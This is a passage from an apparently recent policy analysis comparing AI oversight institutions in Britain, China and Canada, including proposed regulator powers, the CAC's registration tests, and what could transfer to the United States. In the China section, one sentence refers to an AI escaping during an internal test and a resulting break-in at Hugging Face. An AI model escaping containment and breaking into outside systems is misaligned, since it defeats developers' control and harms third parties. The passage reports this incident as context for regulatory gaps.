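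The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made up of MPs from three parties, wants to go much further. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any power to access models or stop their release. It called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The proposed regulator could pause dangerous training, delay or prohibit a release and suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

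The regulator would be separate from AISI, which would provide technical evidence. Separating them is probably sensible, because developers may speak more freely to testers who can't punish them. But the regulator would need enough experts of its own to understand the evidence.

The current arrangement is easy to change. No statute protects AISI, and the July reorganisation moved it without a vote in Parliament. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes about 12 months, or three generations of frontier models. AISI resumed testing within three months, so the move doesn't seem to have stopped its work. Parliament has less control over the institute than the prime minister does. The Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI in July and was still waiting for a suitable date in September, when its chair, Liam Byrne, complained to the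 institute's director, Henry de Zoete (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

### China's division of the work

China's rules for public AI services come mainly from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also regulates online content. In 2023 the CAC issued interim measures on generative AI with six other government bodies, including the police, industry and science ministries. The measures are based on existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

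A company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The CAC had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. Officials can decline to complete a registration, so for chatbots and similar products the process works much like licensing.

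Under a national standard for the assessment, the company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, ranging from political subversion to discrimination and commercial violations. In a sample of at least 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer. These tests are easy to repeat, but they are much better at measuring a model's answers than what an agent can do.

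Officials can inspect a service, require the company to explain its training data and algorithms, and suspend the service in serious cases. But the 2023 measures exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China. The measures would therefore largely not cover an escape during an internal test, like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in, though general cybersecurity rules might still require the company to report it.

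In China, both the Communist Party and the state coordinate AI policy. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is also the office of the party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, so it can draw on his authority in a dispute with a ministry. Other bodies lead on other parts of AI policy. In August 2025, for example, the government assigned the National Development and Reform Commission, its economic planning agency, to coordinate a campaign to spread AI through the economy. No one below the top leadership appears to be in charge of both promoting AI and controlling its risks.

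The CAC's technical strength is hard to judge from outside because the agency relies partly on state research institutes and a standards committee. The rules are flexible because the agencies can amend their interim measures without a legislative vote. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 strengthened the statutory basis for AI safety. The government planned a general AI law in 2023 and 2024 but left it out of its 2025 legislative plan.

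### Canada's AI minister

In May 2025, Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed Evan Solomon, a former journalist, as Canada's first Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation. The minister has no separate department and works through the industry department, which also serves the industry minister.

The post came with no new legal powers over developers. An earlier government had proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which included duties for "high-impact" systems, backed by large fines, but the bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Solomon decided not to revive it in full and put more emphasis on economic growth and AI adoption.

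By the start of 2026 the post had led to plans and spending but no binding rules. Solomon appointed a task force on a new national AI strategy and held a 30-day public consultation, which drew more than 11,000 responses. He then postponed the strategy's publication from the end of 2025 to 2026. The 2025 budget set aside about C$926 million over five years for public computing infrastructure.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the government launched in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, is mainly responsible for technical work on safety. This budget is far smaller than AISI's and funds research rather than enforcement. A later prime minister could abolish the AI post or merge it with another without repealing any law.

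### What would not carry over to the United States

The British and Canadian ministerial posts depend on a parliamentary system, in which a prime minister can create a Cabinet post in a day, usually for a member of Parliament, without a confirmation vote. The US Constitution bars members of Congress from holding executive office, and a new department would require a statute and Senate confirmation of its head. A president who wanted an AI minister immediately would have to appoint a White House adviser instead, like David Sacks.

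Burnham's reorganisation would also be harder to copy, because Trump could not abolish the Commerce Department without Congress, although he could have CAISI moved within it. Burnham would find it much easier to pass a frontier AI bill if he decided to support one, since his party has a majority in the House of Commons. The weakness of this system is that MPs can rarely pass such a bill against the government's wishes.

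Parliamentary accountability would not transfer to the United States either. Burnham announced his AI committee while answering questions from senior MPs, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. American presidents don't normally answer to congressional committees, so an official with legal responsibility for AI would have to answer to them instead.

China's arrangement relies on a single party that directs the ministries, the legislature and the courts. A US president can settle disputes between departments, but can't direct Congress or a judge. American courts would almost certainly strike down political content tests like China's under the First Amendment. A simple duty to register a model would be much easier to defend, and the FRONTIER Act contains a version of one.

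AISI's staffing and funding don't depend on the form of government, so Congress could build something similar by funding CAISI properly. Congress could also give an American office most of the AI Office's powers. The main exception may be the power to fine, which the Commission can exercise itself, subject to review by the EU's courts. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury trial when the government seeks civil penalties. An American AI office might therefore have to win in court before it could collect a large fine.
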